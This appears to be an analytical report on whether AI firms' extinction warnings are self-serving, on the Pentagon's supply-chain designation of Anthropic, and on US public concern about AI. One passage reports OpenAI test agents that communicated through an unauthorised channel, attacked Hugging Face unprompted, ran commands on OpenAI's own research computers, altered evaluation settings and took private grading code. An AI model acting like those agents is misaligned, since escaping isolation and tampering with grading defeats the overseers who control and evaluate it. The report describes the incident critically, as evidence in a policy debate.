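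ABC News' *Anthropic and OpenAI sound the alarm on AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report, describes how the companies stood to gain from their warnings, since they needed fresh capital before their share sales and wanted public favour and a say in their own safety rules. A real slowdown would be expensive for both, because investors are paying for rapid growth. But Legum (2026), in *Is AI safety a smokescreen?*, called Amodei's remedies "relatively toothless" and saw no substantive sign that Anthropic was restraining its own work. OpenAI told the AP that it had recently paused training of its most advanced models, which is a greater sacrifice than publishing an essay.

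A company about to sell shares also has a legal reason to disclose serious risks, since investors can sue if it hides them. Some warnings that look like advertising may have been written partly to avoid such lawsuits.

### Danger as an advertisement

Critics make three different accusations against the companies, and people often confuse them. One is that warning of danger helps sell the product. Serazio (2026), in *AI "might kill us all." That's still a savvy sales pitch*, argues that if a technology sounds able to wipe out civilisation, it also sounds easily capable of answering a customer's emails. Serazio, a professor of communication at Boston College, thinks the warnings have this effect whether or not anyone intends it, and accepts that the risks may be real. Gary Marcus, a well-known critic of AI hype, told AFP that talk of a slowdown looked like marketing before the share sales.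 He thought its purpose was to soften public hostility by making the company look responsible, rather than to make the product look powerful.

This isn't a very convincing account of what customers want. A business that needs help with its accounts has little reason to prefer software that might break into other companies' computers. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* describes a typical manager who uses AI as a search engine and for writing better emails, and doesn't understand the hype. Investors are a more likely audience, because they are betting on what AI may become, but they don't seem to need frightening warnings to invest. Nvidia, whose chief executive has criticised talk of AI doom, became the world's most valuable company by selling chips for AI.

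### Extinction as a distraction

Another accusation is that warnings about distant danger draw attention away from present harm. Kayser-Bril (2026) makes this argument in *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy*, written for AlgorithmWatch, a non-profit organisation that studies automated decision-making. He starts with the tobacco executives who met in a New York hotel in December 1953 and decided to respond to evidence of harm by asking for more research. He argues that AI executives do something new by pointing to an enormous future harm, which makes present harm look small and suggests that only they can control what they have made.

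His main evidence comes from Europe. A 2021 European Commission document on the risks of AI did not mention the collapse of society. In September 2023 the Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen, repeated the words of the extinction statement, and seconds later she praised voluntary rules that AI companies had designed in the United States. Some months later, he writes, she pushed to water down much of the AI Act, the EU law then under negotiation.

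Sarah Shoker, who used to lead OpenAI's geopolitics team, told the AP that people were once again discussing existential risk at the expense of dangers that exist today. Her example was military AI, which already helps to kill people. Meredith Whittaker, president of the messaging app Signal, makes a similar argument about job losses, surveillance and growing concentrations of power.

The order of events in Europe fits Kayser-Bril's argument, but there were other influences. France and Germany had AI companies of their own to protect, and both governments resisted strict rules for general-purpose models in late 2023. The final law put extra duties on the makers of the most powerful models, so if the extinction statement was meant to spare those companies from regulation, it did not work very well.

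The statement did not make Americans forget present harms either. According to Axios, much of the backlash until September 2026, more than three years after the statement, was about lost jobs, deepfakes, power bills and data centres. The AP also lists hacking by AI agents among the subjects that talk of future threats draws attention away from, but a hacking incident is one of the two main reasons Amodei's essay gives for slowing down. Shoker's example is harder to answer because none of Amodei's three steps deals with weapons already in use. However, Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon was partly about limits the company wanted on military uses of Claude.

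### Rules that keep out rivals

David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was the Trump administration's top AI adviser, has accused Anthropic of "fear-mongering" to win regulation that would sideline its competitors. The AI pioneer Yann LeCun has argued something similar. Reason's *The 'AI safety' movement is making AI less safe* (2026) blames fear of superintelligence for decisions that leave AI less transparent and in fewer hands. Those effects could occur even if everyone involved is sincere. Critics in China see a contest between countries, and TechRadar's *Why are US AI giants calling for 'Pacing The Frontier'* reports that China called the September campaign a "Cold War tactic".

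Regulation can favour large companies. If every AI developer had to pay $20 million a year for safety audits, that would be 0.1% of revenue for a company with sales of $20 billion and 40% for one with sales of $50 million. Rules that apply only to the most advanced models would avoid much of this disparity, and Amodei addresses his plan to "frontier" companies. The rivals it would bind are OpenAI, Google and Meta, which can all afford safety audits.

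A limit on the pace of progress could also help Anthropic, since a slower race suits whoever is ahead. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that Anthropic was winning, and that Amodei wanted the government to make its rivals adopt tests and audits that Anthropic already used. Karpf believes Amodei is sincere but not worried enough to delay the share sale. Amodei is open about the commercial side, writing that coordinated pacing would give companies time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage".

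Karpf also doubts that the evaluators would be independent. If Anthropic's funders pay them well, they have a stake in the company. If they earn a fifth of what the Anthropic employees beside them earn, they will eventually apply for a job at Anthropic. Bank supervisors, whom Amodei cites as a precedent, work inside banks because the government puts them there. But Amodei also calls on governments to require evaluators at the other companies, so his plan isn't purely self-regulation.

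Sacks and Karpf are both suspicious of Anthropic, but Sacks rejects calls for a slowdown, while Karpf wants the government to be tougher. Sacks's charge needs the same scrutiny as the warnings, since he invests in technology and has served an administration that wants AI to advance quickly. LeCun has a commercial interest too, since he runs an AI company worth $3 billion.

Amodei's change of mind about a pause is consistent with both sides' accounts. He writes that a pause made little sense in 2023 because the models of the time were too weak for anyone to learn much from them about controlling dangerous ones. Anthropic was then well behind OpenAI, and by September 2026 it was ahead. His new opinion suited his company, but the models had also become far more capable.

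### The case against a plot

The blogger Scott Alexander, who has long taken AI risk seriously, calls all three accusations "clearly false" in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (2026). His first argument is that many worried experts have no AI company to promote.

His broadest evidence is a 2024 survey by Katja Grace and colleagues of 1,580 researchers who had presented papers at large AI conferences, most of them academics with no company affiliation. Over half saw at least a 10% chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power, and 72% wanted researchers to give AI safety a higher priority. Sandle (2026) reported in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* that more than half of the AI researchers in another survey favoured slowing or stopping the development of frontier AI, the most capable models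 of the day.

Worried researchers may be more likely to answer such questions. Grace has led the survey four times since 2016, according to AI Impacts' *FAQ*, and her team checked for this problem in the 2023 round, which had 2,778 respondents. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* reports that most groups of researchers responded at similar rates. That is reassuring, but the more worried people within each group could still have been more likely to reply.

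*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) reports that 38% of respondents in the 2023 round gave at least a 10% chance to an "extremely bad" outcome such as extinction. The 2024 question was worded differently, so the higher figure does not prove that concern had grown. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* quotes one participant, Tim van Erven of the University of Amsterdam, who regretted taking part because the survey asked about extinction without saying how it would happen. He called such vague ideas a "smokescreen" for more urgent problems. Grace replied that it is important to know whether most AI researchers are concerned. Van Erven's complaint is a good reason not to rely on the exact percentages, but it doesn't explain why so many academics would express this concern if it were only a company's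 sales pitch.

Some people have also made sacrifices to warn about AI. Geoffrey Hinton, who helped invent the methods behind modern AI, left Google in 2023 to speak about the danger. Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024 and refused to sign a promise not to criticise it, which could have cost him $2 million in shares. *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026) reported that Paul Christiano, who left OpenAI in 2021, said in September 2026 that he saw a "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control "in the very near term".

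The concern has reached people outside the field. Gowers (2026), in *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?*, recalls that Jacob Tsimerman won a Fields Medal, the best-known prize in mathematics, and immediately announced that he was leaving mathematical research to work on AI safety. Tsimerman was leaving because he feared extinction and because he saw little future for the kind of mathematics he enjoyed. Gowers, also a Fields medallist, was less worried but agreed to advise Tsimerman's new institute because he did not know how worried he ought to be.

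Independent support of this kind makes a warning much more believable. In the earlier worked example, a self-interested warner's alarm raised belief in a danger to only 9%. If an honest warner then independently raises the same alarm, belief rises to about 63%, compared with 49% for the honest alarm alone. The company's motives therefore matter fairly little once someone trustworthy agrees, though they matter more if that person got the evidence from the company. Axios notes that the large laboratories see unreleased models weeks before the public does, and therefore often warn of progress that nobody outside can check.

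Alexander next argues that the founders were worried before they had companies. Amodei took part in a long debate about the dangers of superintelligence in October 2013, when he did not work in technology. In a July 2017 podcast, as an OpenAI employee, he said he worked mainly on safety and hoped that competing AI organisations could be made to cooperate. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) says he began working on AI's risks in 2016. Altman called superhuman AI "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity" in February 2015, ten months before he helped launch OpenAI.

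This is strong evidence that Amodei believes what he says. It is somewhat weaker evidence for Altman, because a warning can also help someone start a company, and OpenAI recruited its first researchers by promising to develop AI more safely than others would. A long-held belief also doesn't explain the timing of a new warning, since someone who has feared AI since 2013 may still choose to say so most loudly in the months before a share sale.

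Alexander also thinks these would be "incredibly dumb" plots. Events in September 2026 support him, because warning about AI's dangers looked like a very bad way for a company to get light rules and a friendly White House. Axios reported that the laboratories were "in full panic" over public dislike of AI, and that they most feared both parties rushing to slow or stop it. Senator Chris Murphy, a Democrat, accused the companies of a "blind race to build a death machine first". Senator Ted Cruz, a Republican who usually talks about beating China, called the risks "dangerous and frightening". President Trump dismissed the talk of danger as a hoax that would help China.

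Most industries with a dangerous product reassure people rather than warn them. Kayser-Bril himself observes that the nuclear power industry always played down the risk of catastrophe. But AI companies could still have used warnings as a deliberate strategy, even if it was a foolish one. The warnings of 2019 and 2023 had done them very little harm, so an executive might reasonably have expected the same of the next one.

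Some evidence also comes from within the industry. In July 2026, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies, including OpenAI's chief scientist and one of Anthropic's founders, signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a request for the US government to support international work on ways to deliberately slow automated AI development. Rivals trying to shut each other out don't usually sign the same request, though they might if they all wanted to keep out newcomers.

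Alexander's arguments refute the claim that AI companies made up the danger. They are weaker against Serazio and Karpf, who accept that the danger may be real and that Amodei believes in it, but object to what the companies do with the warning.

### Which warnings came true

People who say the companies have cried wolf rarely cite a specific prediction that failed. Few of the warnings said that an existing model was dangerous, and even fewer gave a date.

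| Warning | Models it was about | What had happened by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 could mass-produce fake text (2019) | Existing | No strong evidence of misuse in the first nine months; later models made fake text common |
| Systems beyond GPT-4 pose profound risks (March 2023) | Future | Companies built them without a catastrophe so far |
| AI could cause extinction (May 2023) | Future | Still open |
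| Claude Mythos can find and exploit software flaws (April 2026) | Existing | AI has found flaws in very large numbers; the harm from attackers is less clear |
| A swarm of AI agents could take over the internet (September 2026) | Those of the next 6 to 12 months | Not due until March to September 2027 |

OpenAI's warning about GPT-2 comes closest to a false alarm. The company was worried about the right kind of misuse but was several years too early, and a nine-month delay was a modest precaution. The critics' best example from 2023 is the letter calling for a pause, because companies ignored it and nothing terrible followed. But asking for a pause to reduce a risk is not the same as predicting disaster without one. Amodei (2026) complains in *The Adolescence of Technology* that in 2023 and 2024 some of the least sensible people got the most attention, often through sensational social media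 accounts, and called for extreme measures that the evidence did not justify. He thinks it was clear even then that a backlash would follow.

The break-in at Hugging Face, a website where people share AI models, is a better test of warnings about losing control. In July 2026, OpenAI's AI agents attacked the site without being told to, while the company was testing how well they could hack. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (August 2026), by the evaluation organisation METR, found that about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to keep isolated had communicated through an unauthorised message board. About 700 of them joined the attack. They seem mainly to have been trying to find out how OpenAI was scoring the test. On July 19, five agents also ran commands on OpenAI's own research computers, changed evaluation settings and retrieved private grading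 code, according to an OpenAI account quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI #195* (November 2026).

For years, people worried about AI had predicted incidents like this one, in which a system pursues a goal by means nobody wanted and gets round its barriers. The incident makes those predictions considerably more credible. It is much weaker evidence about the risk of extinction, since nobody was hurt and Amodei himself calls the economic damage minimal. His forecast that a similar swarm could soon take over the internet depends on how fast capabilities grow and whether companies fix the misbehaviour first.

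The incident is also hard to explain as marketing. California sued OpenAI in November, alleging that inadequate safeguards had made the attack foreseeable. Anthropic could have used its rival's incident to promote itself, but Amodei wrote that similar, less severe incidents had happened at Anthropic and that every company should act as if this one had been its own. *Multiple Polls Find Most Americans Think AI is Moving Too Fast* (Hendrix, 2026) notes that agents from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had all intruded on other organisations' systems. Critics can fairly reply that these were failures of ordinary care, which a government could punish without settling any argument about extinction.

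Discoveries of software flaws are one way to test the Mythos warning. Dawn Song, a computer scientist who signed the employees' statement in July, wrote that AI agents found and exploited real flaws in her group's tests. Clubic's *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025* (November 2026) reports more than 100,000 flaws recorded in 2026 by mid-November, over twice the total for 2025. The security firm VulnCheck attributes most of the increase to AI.

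The share of flaws that attackers exploit stayed near 1.4%, but 1.4% of 100,000 is 1,400 flaws, while the same share of the 2025 total would be fewer than 700. However, defenders found many of the new flaws, and a repaired flaw is not much use to a criminal, but repairs are slow. Infosecurity Magazine reported in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (November 2026) that VulnCheck had examined Anthropic's public list of flaws found by AI. VulnCheck counted 217 marked as fixed and another 4,866 that Anthropic had reported to the people responsible for the software, so only about 4% had been fixed.

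Anthropic was therefore right that AI could find flaws on a new scale. The slow repairs also support its decision to hold Mythos back, since a public release would have given attackers the same tool while most of the flaws were still unfixed. Nobody knows how much damage the delay prevented, because there is no way to observe what attackers would have done with the model.

### Benefit and intent

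The documented benefits are mostly attention and a role in policymaking. GPT-2 made OpenAI famous outside its field, von der Leyen used the words of a statement that both chief executives had signed, and in September 2026 the two companies helped decide which proposals Washington discussed. Any financial benefit is a guess, because no study appears to have separated the effect of the warnings from the effect of products that hundreds of millions of people were using.

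There is even less evidence of intent. The AP's experts and former officials said the companies appeared to be seeking public favour, but they inferred this from timing. Kayser-Bril thinks executives more likely noticed how well the story worked and kept telling it than secretly agreed on a strategy.

One of the few published accounts of a private discussion, however, suggests that an OpenAI executive saw caution as an obstacle to fundraising rather than a way to do it. In 2017 Amodei hired Page Hedley, a former public-interest lawyer, to advise OpenAI on policy and ethics. Hedley suggested to executives that AI laboratories could form a coalition to avoid a catastrophic arms race. He told the New Yorker, which Alexander quotes, that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, kept returning to the question "So how do we raise more money?" This account relies on Hedley's memory of a single executive,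 nine years before the share filings.

Internal company documents would be better evidence. Historians know what cigarette executives planned because lawsuits eventually forced tobacco companies to hand over theirs. California's case against OpenAI could similarly reveal what the company's leaders said to each other about danger, money and the timing of their warnings.

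## Has the US government used security claims about AI as bargaining leverage?

The US government has used a security claim about AI as bargaining leverage at least once. In February 2026 Pete Hegseth, the head of the Pentagon, threatened to label Anthropic a risk to the military's supply chain unless it accepted a contract term, and then did so. Federal judges disagree about whether the label reflected a real security concern. American officials have also treated restrictions on the Chinese company Huawei and on Nvidia's chips as things to trade. There is little sign so far that this has made courts, companies or allies less likely to believe later security claims.

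### The contract dispute

The fullest account of the Anthropic case is Judge Rita Lin's ruling in *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War* (Northern District of California, 2026). US defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. The Pentagon gave Anthropic a top-secret clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 the two signed an agreement worth up to $200 million. Throughout this time, Anthropic's terms for military users banned mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which an AI system picks and attacks targets by itself.

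In the autumn of 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to replace its restrictions on the use of Claude with permission for "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept two, on autonomous targeting and surveillance. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough to choose targets alone, and that surveillance law did not account for what AI could do. He repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

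The Pentagon had a reasonable case for wanting the change, because an elected government, unlike a software company, answers to voters for how it fights. Tech Policy Press' *Anthropic's Red Lines Are No Substitute for Public Law* warns against letting private firms use their leverage to settle basic questions of privacy and national security. Emil Michael, the Pentagon official who led the negotiations, also said that Anthropic had wanted officers to call the company in real time if they needed an exception, which no commander would want to do in the middle of a battle.

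### The ultimatum

Hegseth met Amodei on February 24, 2026. According to Anthropic's head of policy, whose account the government did not dispute, Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns understandable. He said nothing about its models being unsafe or open to tampering. He then gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on February 27 to accept the new term. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk and cut it off from the Pentagon's partners and other agencies, or he might instead use the Defense Production Act, which lets the government compel companies to supply what national defence requires.

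Hegseth used the security label as leverage, since he offered to withhold it in return for a concession. That offer doesn't show whether he believed in the risk.

Amodei refused publicly on February 26. The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products. Hegseth announced the designation about an hour later and told every company that does business with the military to end all commercial activity with Anthropic. The government's lawyers later conceded that no law allowed him to impose that wider ban.

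The written justification came afterwards, in a four-page memo dated March 2. In it, Michael warned that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation. Hegseth signed the formal designation on March 3, and Anthropic received notice of it on March 4. That same morning, Michael emailed Amodei about the latest draft of the contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

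The government remained interested in Anthropic's products. In April, White House officials discussed working with the company on Claude Mythos, a model Anthropic had withheld from the public, and news reports said the National Security Agency had begun using it.

### Two laws and two rulings

Hegseth had based the designation on two laws, sections 3252 and 4713. Anthropic could challenge the section 3252 designation before Lin in California, but Congress required challenges under section 4713 to go to the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit. Two courts therefore reviewed nearly the same decision, and they reached opposite results.

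In March Lin temporarily blocked the section 3252 designation, along with Trump's order and Hegseth's ban. On April 8 the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the section 4713 designation while it considered the case. According to Clearinghouse's case summary, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the judges weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm" to one company against having a court manage how the Pentagon obtains AI during an active military conflict.

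Lin issued her final ruling on August 27. The D.C. Circuit ruled on September 25 in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the 2–1 majority.

| | Judge Lin, section 3252 | D.C. Circuit majority, section 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Who can pose the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| What that party might do | Sabotage, maliciously add unwanted functions, or otherwise subvert a system | Sabotage, maliciously add unwanted functions, extract data, or otherwise manipulate a product |
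| Does an open refusal of contract terms count? | No | It can, because motive doesn't matter |
| Why the government acted | Largely to punish public criticism | Because Anthropic refused an essential contract term |
| Did Anthropic get a fair chance to respond? | No | Yes, after the designation |
| Result | Unlawful | Upheld |

Much of the disagreement comes from the wording of the laws. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) reports that the majority had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions under the narrower definition. Katsas accepted that Anthropic's intentions might be noble, but held that section 4713's definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". He reasoned that by training Claude to decline certain tasks, Anthropic was manipulating how Claude worked and could deny the military a function it needed.

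The judges also interpreted the facts differently. Michael's memo suggested that Anthropic might interfere with Claude through a hidden backdoor. By the time Lin ruled, the government no longer defended that claim. Anthropic had shown that it could not alter, switch off or observe a model once the Pentagon installed it, and that the Pentagon tested each new version before using it. Lin also noted that the government had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose inner workings nobody can fully inspect.

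The D.C. Circuit majority was more concerned with future versions. Katsas wrote that the Pentagon can't use AI systems "trapped in amber", and that Anthropic shapes Claude's behaviour each time it trains a new one. He added that Claude's restrictions had already stopped it from doing tasks for government users more than once. Lin thought one such incident, at the CDC, showed very little. The agency had been using the ordinary commercial version of Claude, which refused some prompts, and Anthropic had worked promptly to fix the problem.

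Both courts also considered an incident in which an Anthropic executive questioned a contractor's use of Claude in a military operation. Media reports in the court record linked the incident to the January 2026 capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Katsas thought the incident left the Pentagon unsure whether Claude would work when needed. Lin pointed out that Anthropic had done nothing to stop the operation, and that Amodei had told the Pentagon before the designation that the company had no objection.

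### The dissent and the request for a rehearing

Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson, who dissented in the D.C. Circuit, thought Anthropic did not meet even the broader law's definition. At the hearing in May, she had called Hegseth's decision a "spectacular overreach", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. CCIA's *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) quotes her view that Congress was worried about "nefarious actors" who commit subversive acts by deceptive means. Anthropic had stated its restrictions openly in a contract.

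The majority relied on a dictionary in which "manipulate" can simply mean to operate or control something skilfully. Henderson read the word alongside the words around it in the law, such as "sabotage", which suggest bad intent. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, similarly argues that Congress's own words describe a different kind of threat. CCIA, a technology trade association, has an interest in the dispute because its members sell to the government and it had supported Anthropic in court.

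Henderson also thought the ruling could affect the next negotiation, because whichever company replaces Anthropic would have to accept the Pentagon's terms or risk being treated as a national security threat itself. If she is right, Hegseth or a successor could make the February threat to any supplier of information technology, with more confidence that a court would uphold it.

On October 13, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit for a rehearing, arguing that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The court had not answered by November 20, when Morse predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* (2026) that it would probably agree, because it had reversed rulings that favoured the executive branch in three major cases since 2018.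 The section 4713 designation remains in force until the court decides.

### Leverage, pretext or both

A *pretext* is a stated reason that isn't the real one. Hegseth could have used the designation as leverage without its being a pretext, if he sincerely believed that Anthropic's restrictions endangered troops and that a better contract would remove the danger. This is the government's best defence. It would also explain the ultimatum, because accepting "all lawful uses" would reduce the risk, and Hegseth would no longer need the designation.

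The defence is much weaker for the danger Michael described. Signing a contract would not make a company safe if it was willing to sabotage its own software in wartime. The government's lawyers argued in Lin's court that Anthropic could secretly alter its models whatever the contract allowed. If the Pentagon really feared this, Hegseth should not have offered to drop the designation in return for a signature, and Michael should not have been hurrying to finish a deal the day after the designation.

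Lin saw a similar contradiction in the threat to use the Defense Production Act, which would have treated Anthropic as essential to national security rather than dangerous to it. That argument is weaker than it looks, because a military can depend on a supplier it considers worryingly unreliable. But it wouldn't force a supplier to deliver more if it believed the supplier was sabotaging the product.

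The public statements also make it hard to believe that the government was acting only to protect security. Trump called Anthropic a "radical left, woke company", and Hegseth accused it of arrogance and "corporate virtue-signaling". Michael's memo listed the company's "increasingly hostile manner through the press" among the reasons its risk had grown. Talking to the press might anger officials negotiating with the company, but it doesn't make the company's software more dangerous.

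Dean Ball, who had advised Trump's White House on AI, largely agreed. *Anthropic's Position Merits Support*, from the Foundation for American Innovation, reports his argument that the Pentagon had signed a contract containing both restrictions and was now strong-arming a private company to escape them.

The claim of sabotage was therefore probably a pretext or a great exaggeration. The narrower worry, that a supplier's limits might stop a tool from working when soldiers needed it, was probably sincere. But the Pentagon could have addressed that by switching suppliers, which Anthropic had offered to help it do. The government replied that switching would not keep Claude out of its contractors' products. Lin found no mention of that problem in Michael's memo, but the D.C. Circuit majority accepted that a clean break was simpler than examining every contractor's use of Claude.

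Anthropic also made a safety claim while negotiating, when it said Claude was unfit for autonomous weapons. Michael accused it of using the talks for publicity. But holding out was risky for the company, which estimated that the government's measures could cost it several billion dollars of revenue in 2026. Its refusal is therefore evidence that it believed what it said, though somewhat weaker evidence if it expected the publicity to win it other customers. The government's lawyers pointed out that Anthropic's revenue had grown that spring, but by then Lin had blocked most of the measures.

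### Huawei and the trade deal

American officials had mixed security with trade negotiations before. In December 2018 Canada arrested Meng Wanzhou, Huawei's chief financial officer, because US prosecutors wanted to try her for fraud connected with sanctions on Iran. Days later Trump told Reuters that he would intervene in her case if it helped him secure a trade deal with China. In May 2019 his administration restricted American companies' sales to Huawei on security grounds. About a week later Trump called Huawei "very dangerous" and said in the same remarks that the company might be part of a trade deal.

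In its defence, the government said the president's remarks did not describe its policy. John Demers, who ran the Justice Department's national security division, told senators in December 2018 that his department enforced the law and did not do trade. When Trump agreed in June 2019 to let American companies sell more to Huawei, officials said this covered only products that posed no security problem. Later events partly support this defence. Trump had talked about giving up the security measures for a deal, but he mostly didn't. The January 2020 trade agreement left Huawei out, and the administration tightened the restrictions on the company that May.

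Trump's remarks still damaged the case against Meng. Chrystia Freeland, Canada's foreign minister, warned that countries should not use extradition for political ends. Canada's ambassador to China said the remarks gave Meng a strong argument against extradition, and he lost his job after another comment about the case. Meng's lawyers made that argument in court, but the judge had not ruled on it when she reached an agreement with US prosecutors in 2021.

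Allied decisions about Huawei's equipment give a more mixed picture. Australia had barred Huawei from its 5G mobile networks in August 2018, before Trump's remarks, so his bargaining can't have influenced that decision. Despite American warnings, Britain allowed Huawei a limited role in January 2020. It reversed that decision in July, mainly because new US sanctions had cut Huawei off from the chips it relied on, which made the company's future equipment harder to trust. Britain may have been no more convinced by the American warnings than before.

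American judges showed little sign of doubt. In 2021 a federal appeals court in New Orleans rejected Huawei's challenge to a rule that stopped telephone companies from spending federal subsidies on equipment from suppliers that regulators considered a security threat.

### Chips for a share of the revenue

The government did trade away a security measure in the Nvidia case. In April 2025 it stopped Nvidia from selling its H20 chip to China without a licence, citing the risk that the chips would end up in a Chinese supercomputer. Three months later it told Nvidia it would grant licences. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described the restriction as a "negotiating chip" in trade talks with China, and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick linked lifting it to Chinese exports of rare-earth magnets. In August Trump confirmed that Nvidia and its competitor AMD would also pay the government 15% of their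 revenue from such chip sales to China.

Paying the government a share of the revenue does not make a chip safer to export. If Nvidia sold China $10 billion worth of H20s, the Treasury would receive $1.5 billion, and China would receive the same chips as it would without the payment. Critics in both parties objected that the government was putting a price on national security. Lawyers also questioned whether the arrangement was legal, because the US Constitution forbids taxes on exports.

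Trump replied that the H20 was obsolete, and Lutnick said that selling China Nvidia's fourth-best chip would keep Chinese developers dependent on American technology. This is a serious argument, and many people in the industry had made it before any money was involved. But it implies that either the April restriction had been unnecessary or the government had changed its mind about the danger within three months.

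A government that trades away a restriction also reveals roughly how dangerous it thinks the product is. A sensible government would sell only if

expected harm from the sale < revenue + other gains from the sale

Observers of the Nvidia deal could infer that officials thought magnets, a share of the revenue and China's continued reliance on American chips were worth more than avoiding the expected harm. They could reasonably give less weight to the next warning about a similar chip. They would have less reason to doubt a warning about a much more powerful chip, since the government had never said that all chips were equally dangerous.

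In response to the offer, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain whether the H20 contained backdoors, and officials discouraged Chinese companies from buying it. This had little to do with American credibility. Beijing may have had a real concern, but it also wanted to help its own chipmakers, so its warning was open to the same suspicion as the American ones.

### Whether later claims have lost belief

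Lin's ruling is the clearest evidence that the government can lose credibility by using a security claim as leverage. She cited Hegseth's threats, Michael's friendly email and the talks about Mythos as reasons to doubt that anyone really feared sabotage. But she disbelieved the same claim that Hegseth had used as leverage, while the cry-wolf effect concerns whether people believe later claims.

Judges have not become generally sceptical of security claims since. Lin contrasted the Anthropic case with a 2026 decision in which another appeals court upheld an executive order that a federal employees' union had challenged. That court accepted the security justification even though hostile remarks about the government's opponents had accompanied the order. A month after Lin rejected the Pentagon's reasoning, two appeals judges deferred to it. Both were Trump appointees, so their deference may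 be weak evidence of how other judges would respond.

In August 2026 the D.C. Circuit made it harder for the government to rely on a security claim alone. In a case brought by Hesai, which the Pentagon had listed as a Chinese military company, the court held that the government must normally give a company notice and a chance to reply before applying such a label. The judges were protecting the company's right to reply rather than doubting the Pentagon's claim.

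People with long experience of security claims doubted the designation. Leon Panetta, a former defense secretary and CIA director, filed a brief supporting Anthropic, as did groups of former national security officials and retired senior officers. *Ex-Judges Say Anthropic Case Doesn't Merit Court Deference* (Foretek, 2026) reports that nearly 150 former judges urged the D.C. Circuit not to defer simply because the government invoked national security. But these briefs don't show that their signers would disbelieve the next designation, because they objected only to this one and some had political reasons to oppose this administration.

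In a later security measure, on June 12, 2026, the government barred Anthropic from giving foreign nationals access to its newest models. After the events of February, this could have looked like more retaliation. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, criticised the secrecy and suddenness of the decision. The blogger SE Gyges (2026), in *Did Anthropic Ask For This?*, argued that Anthropic had brought it on itself, because days earlier Amodei had called for the government to have the power to block dangerous models. Neither simply refused to believe the government, though two commentators are far too few to show what most people believed.

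Companies' behaviour is even weaker evidence of what they believe. More than a hundred of Anthropic's business customers contacted it in alarm after the designation, and some of the government's contractors began looking for ways to stop using Claude. After the September ruling, lawyers writing in Law360's *What Anthropic Security Ruling Means For Gov't Contractors* advised contractors to consider dropping Anthropic's products entirely. A contractor that thinks the designation is nonsense still has to obey it to keep its contracts, so the government could get the response it wanted without convincing anyone, as with the Title 42 border order.

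Belief in the label would matter more among those who are free to ignore it, such as a foreign government or a hospital deciding whether to keep using an AI model. For them, the D.C. Circuit's broad definition makes the label less informative. Suppose the Pentagon has 10,000 software suppliers, of which 5 might sabotage their products and 45 others insist on terms it dislikes. If it labels only suspected saboteurs, and catches all 5 but wrongly accuses 5 other companies, a labelled company has a 50% chance of being a saboteur. If it also labels 15 of those 45 for insisting on their terms, the chance falls to 5 in 25, or 20%.

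These invented numbers show how the label could lose at least half its value without the Pentagon lying. A hospital would still have good reason to investigate, because 20% is 400 times the risk from an average supplier. But it would have much less reason to switch off a system its patients depended on before finding out which kind of company it was dealing with.

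## Are warnings about AI believed less than before?

Americans do not seem to believe warnings about AI less than they did in 2023. Concern that AI might wipe out humanity fell in 2024 and then recovered. In September 2026, a researcher's resignation drew far more attention than earlier resignations over safety. Most people distrust the leaders of AI companies, but more people think those leaders believe their warnings than think the warnings are marketing.

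### Concern since 2023

In April 2023, YouGov asked Americans how concerned they were, if at all, about "the possibility that AI will cause the end of the human race on ...". This is the best question for tracking belief. YouGov asked it again that November, and MarketingProfs, a marketing website, reported the result for late 2024. The latest overall figure comes from a YouGov poll in June 2025.

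| When YouGov asked | Adults surveyed | Very or somewhat concerned |
|---|---|---|
| April 2023 | 20,810 | 46% |
| November 2023 | 1,989 | 43% |
| November–December 2024 | 1,110 | 36% |
| June 2025 | 1,112 | 43% |

Concern fell by ten points in 20 months, while well-known people kept warning of catastrophe and none came. A cry-wolf effect could explain the drop, but so could fading novelty, since ChatGPT was only four months old in April 2023. The later rise from 36% to 43% is harder to reconcile with a cry-wolf effect, because the warnings continued and there was still no catastrophe. But that rise is only a little larger than chance might produce, since the smaller polls have a margin of error of about four points.

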